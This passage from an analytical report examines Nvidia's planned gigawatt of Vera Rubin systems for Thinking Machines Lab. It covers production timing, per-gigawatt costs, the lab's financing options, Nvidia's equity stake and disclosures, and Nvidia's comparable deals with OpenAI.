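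Both multiples are for serving. For training, Nvidia projects that Vera Rubin will need a quarter as many GPUs as the GB200 NVL72. The projection is for a mixture-of-experts model (one that uses only a small part of its parameters for each token) with 10 trillion parameters, trained on 100 trillion tokens in a month. It is fairly plausible, because most of the gain would come from the chip's higher arithmetic rate. A Rubin GPU is rated at 35 petaflops for four-bit training, compared with 10 for each GPU in a GB300 rack.

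But each Rubin GPU draws considerably more power than a Blackwell one, so a quarter as many GPUs would need more than a quarter of the power. On Epoch AI's 8-bit measure, a megawatt of Vera Rubin at Noetra's ratio provides roughly twice as much computing as a megawatt at Colossus 2, which uses Blackwell GPUs. A company that wants the gigawatt mainly for training can more safely assume a twofold gain than a tenfold one.

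### Production and the early-2027 start

Vera Rubin was in volume production by December 2026. Nvidia (2026) said on 31 May that production shipments would begin in the autumn, but they began slightly early, in August. That month, Nvidia expected to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in its third quarter, which ran to late October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. By 17 November, racks were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius, the Chinese outlet 钛媒体 reported in *英伟达称Vera Rubin NVL72已开始出货，创公司史上最快产品爬坡纪录*. Nvidia said production had increased faster than for any previous product in its history.

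On 1 December, Ian Buck, an Nvidia vice-president, said the company was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month, which is at least 72,000 GPUs if all of them are NVL72s. At that rate and Noetra's ratio, the Thinking Machines gigawatt would take up nearly three months of Nvidia's entire output.

Thinking Machines will not get the entire output. A thousand racks a month is about 4.4 gigawatts a year, and OpenAI's existing and planned commitments alone total about 12 gigawatts, though not all of that is necessarily for Vera Rubin. Output is still growing. EconoTimes' *ASUS Plans Q4 Shipment Ramp for NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Racks* (2026) reports that ASUS, one of the companies that build the racks, plans to ship more in the fourth quarter, but it gave no numbers.

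The delay reported in 2026 concerns Kyber, a later rack design that links 144 Rubin Ultra GPUs, and does not affect the NVL72 racks that Nvidia is already shipping. Nvidia originally planned Kyber for 2027, according to Jon Peddie Research. In July, SemiAnalysis reported that it would slip by about a year, to 2028, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA откладывает выпуск стоек Kyber на год и отказывается от архитектуры NVL72×2* (2026). *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huang said Nvidia's plans were intact but did not address the rumour. A Kyber delay could affect the later years of the Thinking Machines agreement if the companies planned to use Rubin Ultra for part of the gigawatt, but they have not said so.

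An early-2027 start is therefore plausible as far as the machines are concerned. It would be even easier if the first installation is small or if Thinking Machines rents the racks from a cloud company that already has them running, such as Google Cloud, which already supplies it. At the Washington conference, Nvidia and Foxconn also presented a container that holds seven Vera Rubin racks. They say it can cut installation from about six months to as little as 14 days once a site is ready. One container would have 504 GPUs, about a quarter of one per cent of the gigawatt, and the companies could count it as a start under the wording of the March announcement.

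Models trained on new hardware also take time to appear. Lockwood (2026) points out in *GTC 2026 recap* that Microsoft had its first GB200 NVL72 running in October 2024, but OpenAI released its first model trained partly on such machines only in December 2025, and its first trained entirely on them in February 2026. If Thinking Machines starts using Vera Rubin in early 2027, the same delay of 14 to 16 months would mean a model in the spring or summer of 2028. Thinking Machines may be faster, because the GB200 NVL72 was Nvidia's first rack with 72 linked GPUs and the company has already trained models on its successor.

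## What the gigawatt costs and how it could be paid for

Nvidia estimates that a data centre with a gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems costs about $60 billion, of which about $40 billion goes to Nvidia. Thinking Machines had raised just over $2 billion when it announced the agreement, enough to buy about a twentieth of the Nvidia equipment. The company will almost certainly have to rent most of the capacity or borrow to pay for it.

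### Nvidia's revenue and the cost of the whole site

Nvidia's revenue from a gigawatt is only part of what the whole site costs, though news reports often confuse the two. On Nvidia's August 2026 earnings call, Kress said the company's "revenue opportunity" per gigawatt had grown from roughly $18 billion with Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, to $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with Vera Rubin. Huang said on the same call that a gigawatt of data centre now cost $60 billion, up from about $30 billion five years earlier. The $20 billion that does not go to Nvidia presumably pays for land, the building, power equipment, cooling and other suppliers' hardware.

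In March, The Next Web wrote that Huang had put the cost of a gigawatt at "up to $50 billion". The figure probably comes from Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held in August 2025, when Huang said that a one-gigawatt site cost $50 billion to $60 billion and that Nvidia's part was about $35 billion. Later in the call he shortened the range to $50 billion, which was its low end, although The Next Web presented it as a maximum.

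Three months later, on Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), an analyst said he had heard estimates of $25 billion to $40 billion for Nvidia's part and asked which one the company used. Huang answered with a figure for each generation.

| Call | Hopper | Blackwell | Rubin | Whole site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | – | About $35 billion, generation not specified | – | $50–60 billion |
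| November 2025 | $20–25 billion | About $30 billion | "Probably higher" | – |
| August 2026 | $18 billion | $25 billion | $40 billion | $60 billion |

The Hopper and Blackwell figures fell between the last two calls, although Nvidia was already selling both generations, and neither executive explained why. The later figures are probably more careful, because Kress was reading prepared remarks and Huang had hedged his answer in November. They also make Vera Rubin look like a bigger step up from Blackwell. Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt rises by 60% on the August 2026 figures, but only by a third if Blackwell brought in $30 billion a gigawatt.

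Thinking Machines may pay Nvidia less than $40 billion. Kress's figure covers Vera processors, Rubin GPUs, the links and networks between them, and Groq chips. She did not give separate prices. Huang said later in the call that most data centres would use Vera Rubin racks without Groq. A buyer could also buy some of its network equipment from other suppliers.

Huang spoke of a gigawatt "of data center", which suggests that he was including cooling and other site loads. The bill could be higher, however, if the Thinking Machines gigawatt covers only the computing equipment. The whole site would then need 1.2 to 1.4 gigawatts by Epoch AI's usual assumption, and Nvidia's part would come to $48 billion to $56 billion.

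In March 2026, Lockwood estimated a far lower cost of $10 billion. He took the $3.3 billion that Microsoft spent on a 450-megawatt Blackwell data centre to imply $7.7 billion for a gigawatt, then raised the figure because memory had become more expensive. But at Nvidia's rate for Blackwell, the Nvidia equipment in a 450-megawatt site would cost about $11 billion, more than three times what Microsoft spent on the whole project. The $3.3 billion therefore probably excludes most of the computing hardware. The $7.7 billion is plausible as an estimate for the building and its power and cooling equipment, and it would fit within the $20 billion that Huang's figures leave for everything Nvidia does not sell.

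Figures from reported talks about SoftBank's planned campus in Ohio are closer to Nvidia's. *Nvidia weighs $250 billion guarantee* (James, 2026) described discussions of a $350 billion deal to finance chips for the ten-gigawatt site, or $35 billion a gigawatt. The $250 billion in the title was for a separate guarantee of OpenAI's lease. That is $25 billion a gigawatt, but it presumably covers years of rent rather than construction.

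"Revenue per gigawatt" can also mean what Nvidia's customers earn by selling tokens. Huang used the measure this way at GTC in March to argue that customers earn back what they spend on the machines. Lockwood objected that the measure leaves out the up-front investment.

### The cost per GPU and per year

At Noetra's ratio of 196,000 GPUs to a gigawatt, $40 billion comes to about $15 million a rack, or $200,000 a GPU. These averages include each rack's share of the networks and other Nvidia equipment, but they are probably still too high. On the August call, Kress said the initial 4.25 gigawatts at the Ohio campus could hold about 1.5 million Nvidia GPUs, which is about 353,000 a gigawatt. The table divides the same $40 billion by different numbers of GPUs.

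| Basis | GPUs per gigawatt | Cost per GPU | Cost per 72-GPU rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noetra, planned | 196,000 | $204,000 | $14.7 million |
| Ohio campus, initial capacity | 353,000 | $113,000 | $8.2 million |
| Nvidia's 100-megawatt design | 400,000 | $100,000 | $7.2 million |

Kress gave the $40 billion and the Ohio GPU count in the same speech, so it makes sense to pair them. At Noetra's ratio, a gigawatt would supply 2,700 racks. If each rack and its share of the other equipment cost about $8 million, the total would be about $22 billion. Thinking Machines would have a much smaller bill, but it would also have little more than half as many GPUs as Nvidia plans for each gigawatt in Ohio.

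Nvidia is also raising its prices. Kress told analysts in August that memory had become much more expensive and that price increases would take effect in the first quarter of fiscal 2028, which begins around the end of January 2027. That is about when Thinking Machines is due to install its first machines. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, also links the price increases to rising costs. If the unpublished contract fixes a price, Thinking Machines may avoid the increase.

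The yearly cost depends mostly on how long the machines stay useful. The example below assumes that the Nvidia equipment stays useful for five years and the rest of the site for 20, and that electricity costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. The 20-year figure matches the period over which Kress said the Ohio site could go through several generations of machines. The five-year figure and the electricity price are illustrative.

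- Nvidia equipment: $40 billion ÷ 5 years = $8 billion a year
- The rest of the site: $20 billion ÷ 20 years = $1 billion a year
- Electricity: 1 million kilowatts × 8,760 hours × $0.08 = $0.7 billion a year

The total is about $9.7 billion a year. Electricity accounts for only about 7% of that, and each extra cent per kilowatt-hour adds $88 million. If the machines are worth running for only four years, the annual total rises by $2 billion.

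The example leaves out staff, repairs and interest. A company that borrowed the full $60 billion at 7% would owe $4.2 billion in interest in the first year, six times the electricity bill.

### What Thinking Machines can afford

The $2 billion seed round would buy the Nvidia equipment for 50 megawatts, since it is 5% of $40 billion. It would cover 33 megawatts if it also had to pay for the rest of the site. Thinking Machines also has to pay salaries. Kress said that roughly 70% of venture capital invested in AI goes on computing. At that rate, the company would have $1.4 billion for computing, enough to buy the Nvidia equipment for 35 megawatts.

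Thinking Machines also has the undisclosed sum that Nvidia invested in March. In September it was in talks to raise $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia, according to *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026). Even $6 billion is only 15% of $40 billion. At the yearly cost above, it would run the full gigawatt for about seven months, and the seed money would run it for about 75 days. To run a gigawatt for years, Thinking Machines would need nearly $10 billion a year from customers and investors.

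Larger labs have the same difficulty. Kress told analysts that the leading labs were growing faster than "their balance sheets and credit profiles can support". Lenders usually want either a long record of profits or a contract with a customer who has one, and even a fast-growing lab may have neither.

### Ways to pay and who bears the loss

A young company can get computing capacity without paying the full price upfront, but someone else then has to put up the money and will want protection in case the company cannot pay. The table shows who would lose money under each arrangement if demand for Thinking Machines' products were too weak to pay for the machines. Most large projects combine several of these arrangements.

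| Arrangement | Who pays at the start | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Buying with investors' money | Thinking Machines' shareholders | The shareholders |
| Borrowing against the chips | The shareholders and a lender | The shareholders, then the lender |
| Leasing a site or machines | The owner | Thinking Machines while it can pay the rent, then the owner |
| Renting from a cloud company | The cloud company and its lenders | Thinking Machines for as long as it has committed to pay, then the cloud company |
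| Using a supplier's guarantee | A lender or landlord | The supplier, up to the limit of the guarantee |
| Building in stages | Whoever funds each stage | The same parties, but only for the stages they have built or ordered |

Buying gives a lab the most control and lets it keep whatever value the machines have left when it stops using them. That value may be small, because Nvidia plans to follow Vera Rubin with Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027 and another generation, Feynman, in 2028, according to Kerravala (2026) in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*. Nvidia has given some large buyers longer to pay, but Kress said these were investment-grade customers, meaning companies that rating agencies consider unlikely to default. A start-up three years old or less would be unlikely to qualify.

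If a borrower stops paying a loan secured on chips, the lender can take the equipment and sell or rent it. Suppose a company buys $40 billion of equipment with $30 billion from a lender and $10 billion from shareholders, then fails after two years with $20 billion still owed. If newer chips have cut the equipment's value to $15 billion, the lender loses $5 billion and the shareholders lose all $10 billion. Lenders can protect themselves by lending a smaller share of the price or demanding faster repayment, but either would be hard on a company with little cash.

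Huang and Kress argue that lenders to Nvidia's customers face limited risk because almost any AI company can use the same machines. If a lab fails, its GPUs can go to another customer. This works well if only one lab is in trouble. If demand falls across the whole industry, many lenders will be trying to rent out used GPUs at once, and the machines will lose value when lenders need them to recover their money.

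Leasing lets a lab pay for the building separately from the machines, which wear out or become obsolete much sooner. A lab might sign a 20-year lease on a site and replace the GPUs in it several times. The lab risks owing rent on a building it no longer needs.

A cloud company that rents out GPUs usually runs the machines too, which suits a small lab. To cover the yearly cost in the example above, it would have to charge roughly $3 to $6 per GPU per hour, depending on how many GPUs the gigawatt powers, even if every GPU were rented all year. In practice it would charge more to cover idle time, interest and profit, so over many years renting would normally cost Thinking Machines more than owning.

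The cloud company still has to finance the building and the machines, and its lenders usually want one reliable customer to commit to the whole site for years. Kress said Nvidia now gets round this with a "take-or-pay" commitment, a promise to pay for part of a site's capacity whether or not anyone uses it. If a cloud company builds 100 megawatts and Nvidia guarantees the income from 40, lenders can count on that income even if no customer has signed up. In return, Nvidia takes a share of the rental revenue above the guaranteed minimum. If demand fails, Nvidia has to pay for the 40 megawatts, and the cloud company and its lenders bear the loss on the other 60.

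This arrangement could help Thinking Machines even if Nvidia guaranteed none of the lab's debts. A cloud company with a minimum income from Nvidia could rent to a young lab on a shorter contract than lenders would otherwise accept.

Within a year, Nvidia became much more willing to support its customers' financing. In November 2025 an analyst asked how much of the coming construction would need vendor financing, in which a supplier lends to, guarantees or invests in its own customers. Huang replied that "our customers' financing is up to them". Fortune (2026) reported that by August 2026 Nvidia could owe up to $108.5 billion under its guarantees. About $3.5 billion of that backed leases by cloud companies, and the other $105 billion or so was for the Ohio campus. The Ohio amount comes to about $25 billion for each of the campus's 4.25 gigawatts of initial capacity, the same rate as in the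 $250 billion guarantee Nvidia reportedly discussed in July.

A guarantee on the same terms for Thinking Machines' gigawatt would thus expose Nvidia to about $25 billion, more than half of what it could expect to earn from the equipment. Nvidia has announced no such guarantee. The unnamed lab whose nearly two gigawatts Nvidia will support is probably a larger company, since Kress said it had already secured substantial Nvidia capacity without help.

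Nvidia is also bringing in outside investors. Kress said it had formed partnerships with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise more than $500 billion for the labs' data centres. At $60 billion a gigawatt, that would pay for about eight gigawatts. She did not say whether Thinking Machines would get any of the money.

Thinking Machines could most easily afford the agreement by building in stages. A tenth of a gigawatt would cost $4 billion for the Nvidia equipment, or $6 billion with the rest of the site, and, on the assumptions above, about $1 billion a year to run. With $6 billion from investors, the company could rent that capacity for several years, though it would have less for everything else. If its products sold well, it could borrow against the revenue to pay for the next stage. Nobody would have to pay for the other 900 megawatts if sales were poor,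 unless the contract already committed someone to buy them.

If the gigawatt is built in stages, later stages may have to wait for power or chips, and prices may rise in the meantime. A stage built in 2028 would also compete with Feynman machines at other labs, unless the companies agreed to install a newer generation than Vera Rubin.

Given its finances, Thinking Machines will most likely start with a small part of the gigawatt, rented from a cloud company or leased from an investor, and add more as it raises money. The companies' public statements allow this because they give no date for reaching the full gigawatt.

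### The Google agreement and the undisclosed site

Google Cloud presented its April 2026 agreement with Thinking Machines as an expansion of capacity the company was already using, for research, platform development and training frontier models. Thinking Machines was one of the first Google customers to rent GB300 NVL72 racks, and Nvidia says the lab is using them to expand Tinker. OpenAI rents the same type of machine from Google to serve ChatGPT.

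SiliconANGLE reported that the agreement is worth "single-digit billions". At slightly over $1 billion, it would take about half of Thinking Machines' seed money, and at the top of the range it would take more than four times that amount. The company presumably pays over several years and expects to raise or earn part of the money later, so Google carries some of the risk that Thinking Machines will be unable to pay. In that case, Google could rent the machines to someone else.

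Much less is public about the gigawatt of Vera Rubin. Thinking Machines Lab and Nvidia named no site, host, power supplier or lender in March, and none appears to have become public by early December 2026.

The size of the project limits which companies could host it. Kress expected Nvidia's neocloud partners, cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs, to have eight gigawatts in total by the end of 2026. A gigawatt for Thinking Machines would equal an eighth of that, so few neoclouds could provide it alone. Google, another very large cloud company or a developer building a new campus could. A first stage of 50 or 100 megawatts would fit into many more existing data centres, and Thinking Machines could rent it without anyone announcing a new site.

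## Nvidia's stake in Thinking Machines, 2025 to 2026

Nvidia invested in Thinking Machines in mid-2025 and again in March 2026. Since September it has reportedly been in talks to invest up to $3 billion more, which would buy about 6.5% of the company. Neither company has disclosed the size of Nvidia's existing stake or what Nvidia paid for it. Nvidia's accounts suggest that its first investment was at most about $370 million.

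A start-up's pre-money valuation is what investors think it is worth before they put in new money, and its post-money valuation is that figure plus the new money. An investor's share is its payment divided by the post-money valuation.

| Date | New money | Pre-money valuation | Post-money valuation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025, seed round | $2 billion | $10 billion | $12 billion | Completed |
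| Late 2025 | Up to $5 billion | $50 billion or more, possibly post-money | Not reported | Talks failed |
| March 2026, Nvidia | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Announced as already made |
| September 2026 | $5–6 billion | At least $40 billion | At least $45–46 billion | In talks |
| November 2026 | $5 billion | $40 billion | About $45 billion | Reportedly close to completion |

The last two rows are almost certainly two accounts of the same round.

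### The seed round of 2025

A seed round is a start-up's first substantial sale of shares to outside investors, and it usually raises a few million dollars. Thinking Machines raised $2 billion in its seed round. In June, Bloomberg's *Murati's Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) gave the company's value before the investment as $10 billion. The company confirmed a $12 billion valuation in July, according to Hinchliffe's *Mira Murati's record-breaking $2 billion seed round made the impossible possible* (2025). The two figures describe the same price, because the second includes the $2 billion raised.

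The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round. Sacra's *Thinking Machines* lists Nvidia, AMD, Cisco, Jane Street, Accel, ServiceNow and the government of Albania, where Murati was born, among the other investors. *Accel in talks to lead $1 billion funding round for Thinking Machines* (Sunil, 2026) also lists GV, the venture capital arm of Google's parent company. Together, the investors bought a sixth of Thinking Machines.

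Nvidia has not said how much of the $2 billion it supplied, but its accounts give a rough upper limit. Nvidia (2026) reported net additions of $299 million to its private shareholdings in the quarter that ended on 27 July 2025, when the seed round closed. Sales could have offset some purchases, but Nvidia sold only $70 million of shares of any kind in that half-year. If it paid when the round closed, it spent at most about $370 million, enough to buy 3.1% of Thinking Machines. It probably spent less, since the total covers all its private investments in that quarter.

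The size of AMD's investment is also undisclosed, so its stake may have been much smaller than Nvidia's. But that stake evidently did not stop Thinking Machines from choosing a competitor's hardware.

### The undisclosed investment of March 2026

The size of Nvidia's second investment is harder to estimate, because the $18.6 billion the company spent on private stakes that quarter could include almost any plausible amount.

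The price is also unknown, and Nvidia's percentage depends on it as much as on the amount invested. An investment of $500 million would have bought 4% of Thinking Machines at a pre-money valuation of $12 billion, the company's valuation after its seed round, but 1.2% at $40 billion. Nvidia may instead have agreed to let the next funding round set the price, as is common when investors and a start-up cannot agree on a valuation. Its percentage would then depend on the round now under discussion.

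### The round reported in September

The Information first reported the new round on 3 September 2026. The first version of *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* cited one person with knowledge of the fundraising. It reported a raise of "at least $1 billion" at a pre-money valuation of $40 billion or more. Accel, one of the seed investors, was in talks to lead the round.

According to Dina, The Information then revised the amount to between $5 billion and $6 billion and added that Nvidia would supply about half, or $2.5 billion to $3 billion. The valuation and lead investor stayed the same.

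Many outlets carried the earlier figure because they had published before the revision or had not noticed it. TechCrunch reported the $1 billion on the afternoon of 3 September, before the change, and Tech Funding News based a full analysis on it the next day. Outlets also tended to drop the words "at least". PYMNTS's *Thinking Machines Lab Seeks $1 Billion at $40 Billion Valuation* kept them in the text but not in the headline, and Sunil wrote that the company was in talks to raise $1 billion. The old figure is still easy to pick up because The Information's headline now has "Billions", but the summary that its page supplies to search engines still has the old figure.

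The revised details came from Andreessen Horowitz's briefing to its own investors about the round, according to an X post by Amir Efrati, a reporter on the story. Venture capital firms mostly invest money from pension funds, university endowments and wealthy families, and report to them on the companies they have backed. Having led the seed round, Andreessen Horowitz was well placed to know what Thinking Machines was discussing. It also had an interest in the outcome, because a higher valuation would raise the reported value of its fund. The briefing is good evidence of the terms under discussion in early September, but it does not show that anyone had agreed to them.

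Those terms are expensive by most standards. Sunil cites a source who put the company's annual revenue run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at more than $100 million. If revenue is only slightly above that, the $40 billion valuation is nearly 400 times annual revenue. It is still less than the $50 billion the company sought in late 2025.

### The November reports

Business Insider first reported in November that Thinking Machines was close to raising $5 billion. Several people familiar with the talks told the publication that Accel was leading the round at a pre-money valuation of $40 billion, and that it could close soon. Realiteti's *Mira Murati drejt një tjetër suksesi* (2026), an Albanian article from 9 November, gives a fairly full summary of the report.

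The two accounts agree on the price and the lead investor, which makes both more credible. The amount is at the bottom of The Information's range. But Realiteti does not mention Nvidia, so the claim that Nvidia would supply about half still depends on the September report.

By early December, no one had publicly confirmed that the round had closed. A few weeks of silence would not be unusual, since Thinking Machines confirmed its seed round in 2025 about three weeks after Bloomberg reported that it had raised the money. But the company's previous attempt to raise about $5 billion failed, and until it or an investor confirms the new round, the $40 billion is a price under negotiation.

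### How much of the company Nvidia would own

Suppose Nvidia puts $3 billion into a $6 billion round at a pre-money valuation of $40 billion.

- Post-money valuation: $40 billion + $6 billion = $46 billion
- Share Nvidia buys: $3 billion ÷ $46 billion = 6.5%
- What existing shareholders keep: $40 billion ÷ $46 billion = 87% of their previous percentages

The last line also applies to Nvidia's older shares, because issuing new shares to raise money reduces every existing owner's percentage. If Nvidia owned 5% before the round, those shares would be 4.3% afterwards, and its total stake would be about 10.9%. If Nvidia supplied half of a $5 billion round, it would buy 5.6% of the company.

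The table adds Nvidia's earlier investments to the 6.5%. It assumes that Nvidia bought 2.5% in the seed round for $300 million, which is close to the most it could have spent, judging by its accounts. The March amounts and valuations are illustrative.

| Assumed March investment | Nvidia's share before the new round | Share after it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 8.7% |
| $500 million at $40 billion pre-money | 3.7% | 9.7% |
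| $500 million at $12 billion pre-money | 6.4% | 12.1% |
| $1 billion at $12 billion pre-money | 10.0% | 15.2% |

Nvidia would thus own roughly a tenth of Thinking Machines, perhaps somewhat more. Any other shares issued since the seed round, for example to employees, would lower these figures a little. The March investment is the main uncertainty, because even a moderate sum could have bought a large stake if Nvidia paid the 2025 price.

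### What Nvidia has to disclose

Thinking Machines is a private company and does not publish accounts or a list of shareholders. Nvidia is publicly traded, so it has to report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission every quarter. Its reports show that it has quickly become a major investor in private companies. According to *Non-marketable Equity Securities*, a note in its annual report, net additions to its private stakes rose from $1.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025 to $17.4 billion in the next. Nvidia then added another $31 billion in six months.

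By 26 July 2026, Nvidia valued its private shareholdings at $47.9 billion, up from $3.8 billion a year earlier. That total excludes about $12.7 billion of holdings that moved to another category in the preceding six months because the companies listed on stock exchanges. Nvidia had also committed to invest $25 billion more, subject to conditions, in "AI model makers, infrastructure financiers, and other private companies", and expected to pay $18 billion of that by the end of January 2027.

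These figures are all totals. Nvidia's notes on private holdings and investment commitments include no company names, prices, percentages or shareholder rights. The $25 billion could include a further payment to Thinking Machines under the March agreement, but nothing in the filing confirms it.

Nvidia can leave Thinking Machines out of its filing because the stake is small for Nvidia. American companies must disclose what is material, meaning important enough to affect an investor's decision, but no general rule requires them to list every private holding. A $3 billion investment would be less than 1% of Nvidia's $320 billion in assets and equal to about five days of its profit. In the same filing, Nvidia does name OpenAI as the customer behind its much larger guarantees for the Ohio campus.

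The values in Nvidia's accounts can also be out of date. Nvidia records a private stake at what it paid and changes the figure only when it finds evidence of a new price, such as a later sale of similar shares, or when the stake has lost value. If it paid $300 million in the seed round, a later round at $40 billion pre-money could raise the recorded value of those shares to about $1 billion, if the company had issued no other shares in the meantime. Nvidia would report the extra $700 million as income without having sold anything.

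Nvidia would be supplying half the money in the round that produced this gain. As lead investor, Accel would normally negotiate the price, and a price Accel has agreed to is better evidence of the shares' value than one Nvidia had set itself. Accel isn't neutral either, since it also owns shares from the seed round.

In the six months to July 2026, Nvidia recorded $23.7 billion of gains on shares in public and private companies, about a sixth of its pre-tax profit. It attributed $7.5 billion of unrealised gains to private holdings, again without naming the companies.

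If Thinking Machines went public, it would probably have to reveal Nvidia's stake. A company that lists in the United States must name shareholders with more than 5% of its voting shares, and Nvidia would hold more than that in every row of the ownership table if its shares carry ordinary votes.

### Voting control and access to information

Owning a tenth of Thinking Machines would give Nvidia little formal control, even with a board seat, because Murati can reportedly outvote all the other directors combined.

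Start-up investors often also negotiate vetoes that do not depend on the board, covering a few decisions such as selling the company or issuing shares that would be repaid before theirs. Neither Nvidia nor Thinking Machines has said whether Nvidia has any vetoes or a board seat, or how many votes its shares carry.

Nvidia's accounting is weak evidence that its stake in Thinking Machines is small and that it has no board seat there. Under American rules, a company with significant influence over another normally uses the equity method, which means reporting its share of the other's profits and losses. Holding 20% of the votes usually counts as significant influence, and a board seat can count too. The equity-method investments that Nvidia reported in July were all in infrastructure financiers, so it was not using the method for Thinking Machines. The evidence is weak because start-up investors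 usually receive preferred shares, which entitle them to be repaid before ordinary shareholders, and the equity method often does not apply to those shares even when the investor has influence.

Information rights could matter more to Nvidia than votes. They typically entitle an investor to regular financial statements and budgets, and sometimes to an observer at board meetings. Most investors use them to monitor their money, but Nvidia is also a supplier, and a budget could show it how much Thinking Machines planned to spend on computing and what it was paying Google. AMD, which is also a shareholder and competes for the same orders, would have a similar interest. Companies often withhold commercially sensitive information from such investors, but Thinking Machines has not said what either chipmaker is entitled to see.

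## Nvidia's agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence

Thinking Machines is one of at least four AI labs that have announced an investment from Nvidia together with plans to use its machines. In September 2025 Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. The deal it completed in 2026 was for only $30 billion, but OpenAI still plans to use at least as much Nvidia hardware as before. Nvidia also agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic in November 2025, and reportedly put $5 billion into Safe Superintelligence in July 2026.

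### OpenAI's letter of intent

OpenAI and Nvidia announced a letter of intent on 22 September 2025 for OpenAI to deploy at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems, or millions of GPUs (OpenAI, 2025). Nvidia said it "intends to invest up to $100 billion", paying "progressively as each gigawatt is deployed". The companies planned to have the first gigawatt, made up of Vera Rubin systems, running in the second half of 2026. They did not say whether their gigawatts included cooling and other site loads.

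They also did not give the size of each payment. Equal payments would have come to $10 billion a gigawatt. Huang estimated at the time that Nvidia's part of a gigawatt cost $35 billion, so such a payment would have covered about 29% of OpenAI's bill from Nvidia. OpenAI would have had to find the rest, as well as the money for land, buildings and power.

Paying in stages protected Nvidia, which would have invested $20 billion rather than $100 billion if OpenAI had stopped after two gigawatts. But a lab needs most of its money before the machines are running, so OpenAI would still have needed lenders or cloud companies to pay for construction.

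The companies expected to settle the details within weeks but had no final agreement four months later. On 30 January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the plan had stalled after some people inside Nvidia expressed doubts. According to Fortune (2026), the Journal also reported that Huang had privately stressed that the agreement was not binding and had criticised a lack of discipline in OpenAI's business approach. When reporters asked Huang the next day whether he was unhappy with OpenAI, he called the idea "nonsense" and promised to invest "a great deal of money".

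A day later, in Taipei, Huang said the $100 billion "was never a commitment", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investment Wasn’t ‘a Commitment,’ Nvidia’s Huang Says* (2026). He said OpenAI had invited Nvidia to invest up to that amount, and Nvidia would go "one step at a time". Nvidia had indeed announced only an intention to invest. His remarks also confirmed part of the Journal's report, that Nvidia was not bound to invest the full sum.

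### The $30 billion investment

On 25 February Nvidia disclosed that it was "finalizing an investment and partnership agreement with OpenAI", but warned that the two might not complete it, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). OpenAI published the new terms two days later in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). It was raising $110 billion at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. By March the round had grown to $122 billion, and at that size Nvidia's $30 billion would buy about 3.5% of the company.

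OpenAI also announced that it would use three gigawatts of Nvidia capacity for serving and two gigawatts of Vera Rubin systems for training. The total of five gigawatts was half the amount in the letter of intent. OpenAI did not mention the letter or any link between Nvidia's payments and the installation of machines.

A week later Huang said that investing $100 billion in OpenAI was "probably not in the cards" because the company planned to go public, possibly by the end of the year. Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Huang Rules Out $100 Billion OpenAI Investment* (2026) quotes him as saying this might be Nvidia's last chance to invest in such a company. The Reuters report carried by CTV News says the $30 billion investment has been finalised and replaces the larger plan.

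The listing is only a partial explanation. Nvidia already owns shares in public companies and could have bought more of OpenAI after it listed, though probably not on the same terms. OpenAI has also moved more slowly than Huang expected. It now plans to list in 2027, and in November it reportedly raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, with up to $9 billion more to come (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Nvidia therefore had at least one more opportunity to invest, but the report's sources did not name the backers.

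Nvidia also does not seem to have paid the whole $30 billion at once. It spent $18.6 billion on private stakes in the quarter to late April, which would not have covered the full amount even if it had all gone to OpenAI. *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Nvidia's share purchases reached $58.1 billion in the nine months to 25 October, easily enough to include the rest. The full OpenAI investment would account for just over half of that total. Neither company has published a payment schedule.

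OpenAI's plans for Nvidia hardware did not shrink when Nvidia's investment did. In August, Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* put OpenAI's existing and planned commitments at about 12 gigawatts, with the possibility of 16. This total is not strictly comparable with the ten gigawatts of 2025, because it includes existing commitments and may count machines OpenAI was already using. Nvidia valued the opportunity at roughly $600 billion through 2030. For 16 gigawatts, that is $37.5 billion per gigawatt, close to the $40 billion Kress gave for Vera Rubin. For 12, it would be $50 billion per gigawatt, so Nvidia was probably including the possible extra four gigawatts.

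OpenAI's first gigawatt is almost certainly behind the schedule in the letter of intent. Secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave among the cloud companies receiving Vera Rubin racks by mid-November. All three already ran older Nvidia machines for OpenAI. But Nvidia's Vera Rubin sales to all customers in the quarter to late October were about $20 billion, enough for half a gigawatt at Kress's rate. OpenAI would need to receive most of Nvidia's output since August to have a full gigawatt by the end of the year.

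### The Ohio guarantee

Nvidia also supports OpenAI through its guarantee for the Ohio campus. In August Nvidia (2026) announced that SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, would build, own and operate the data centre and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. The first capacity is due in 2028.

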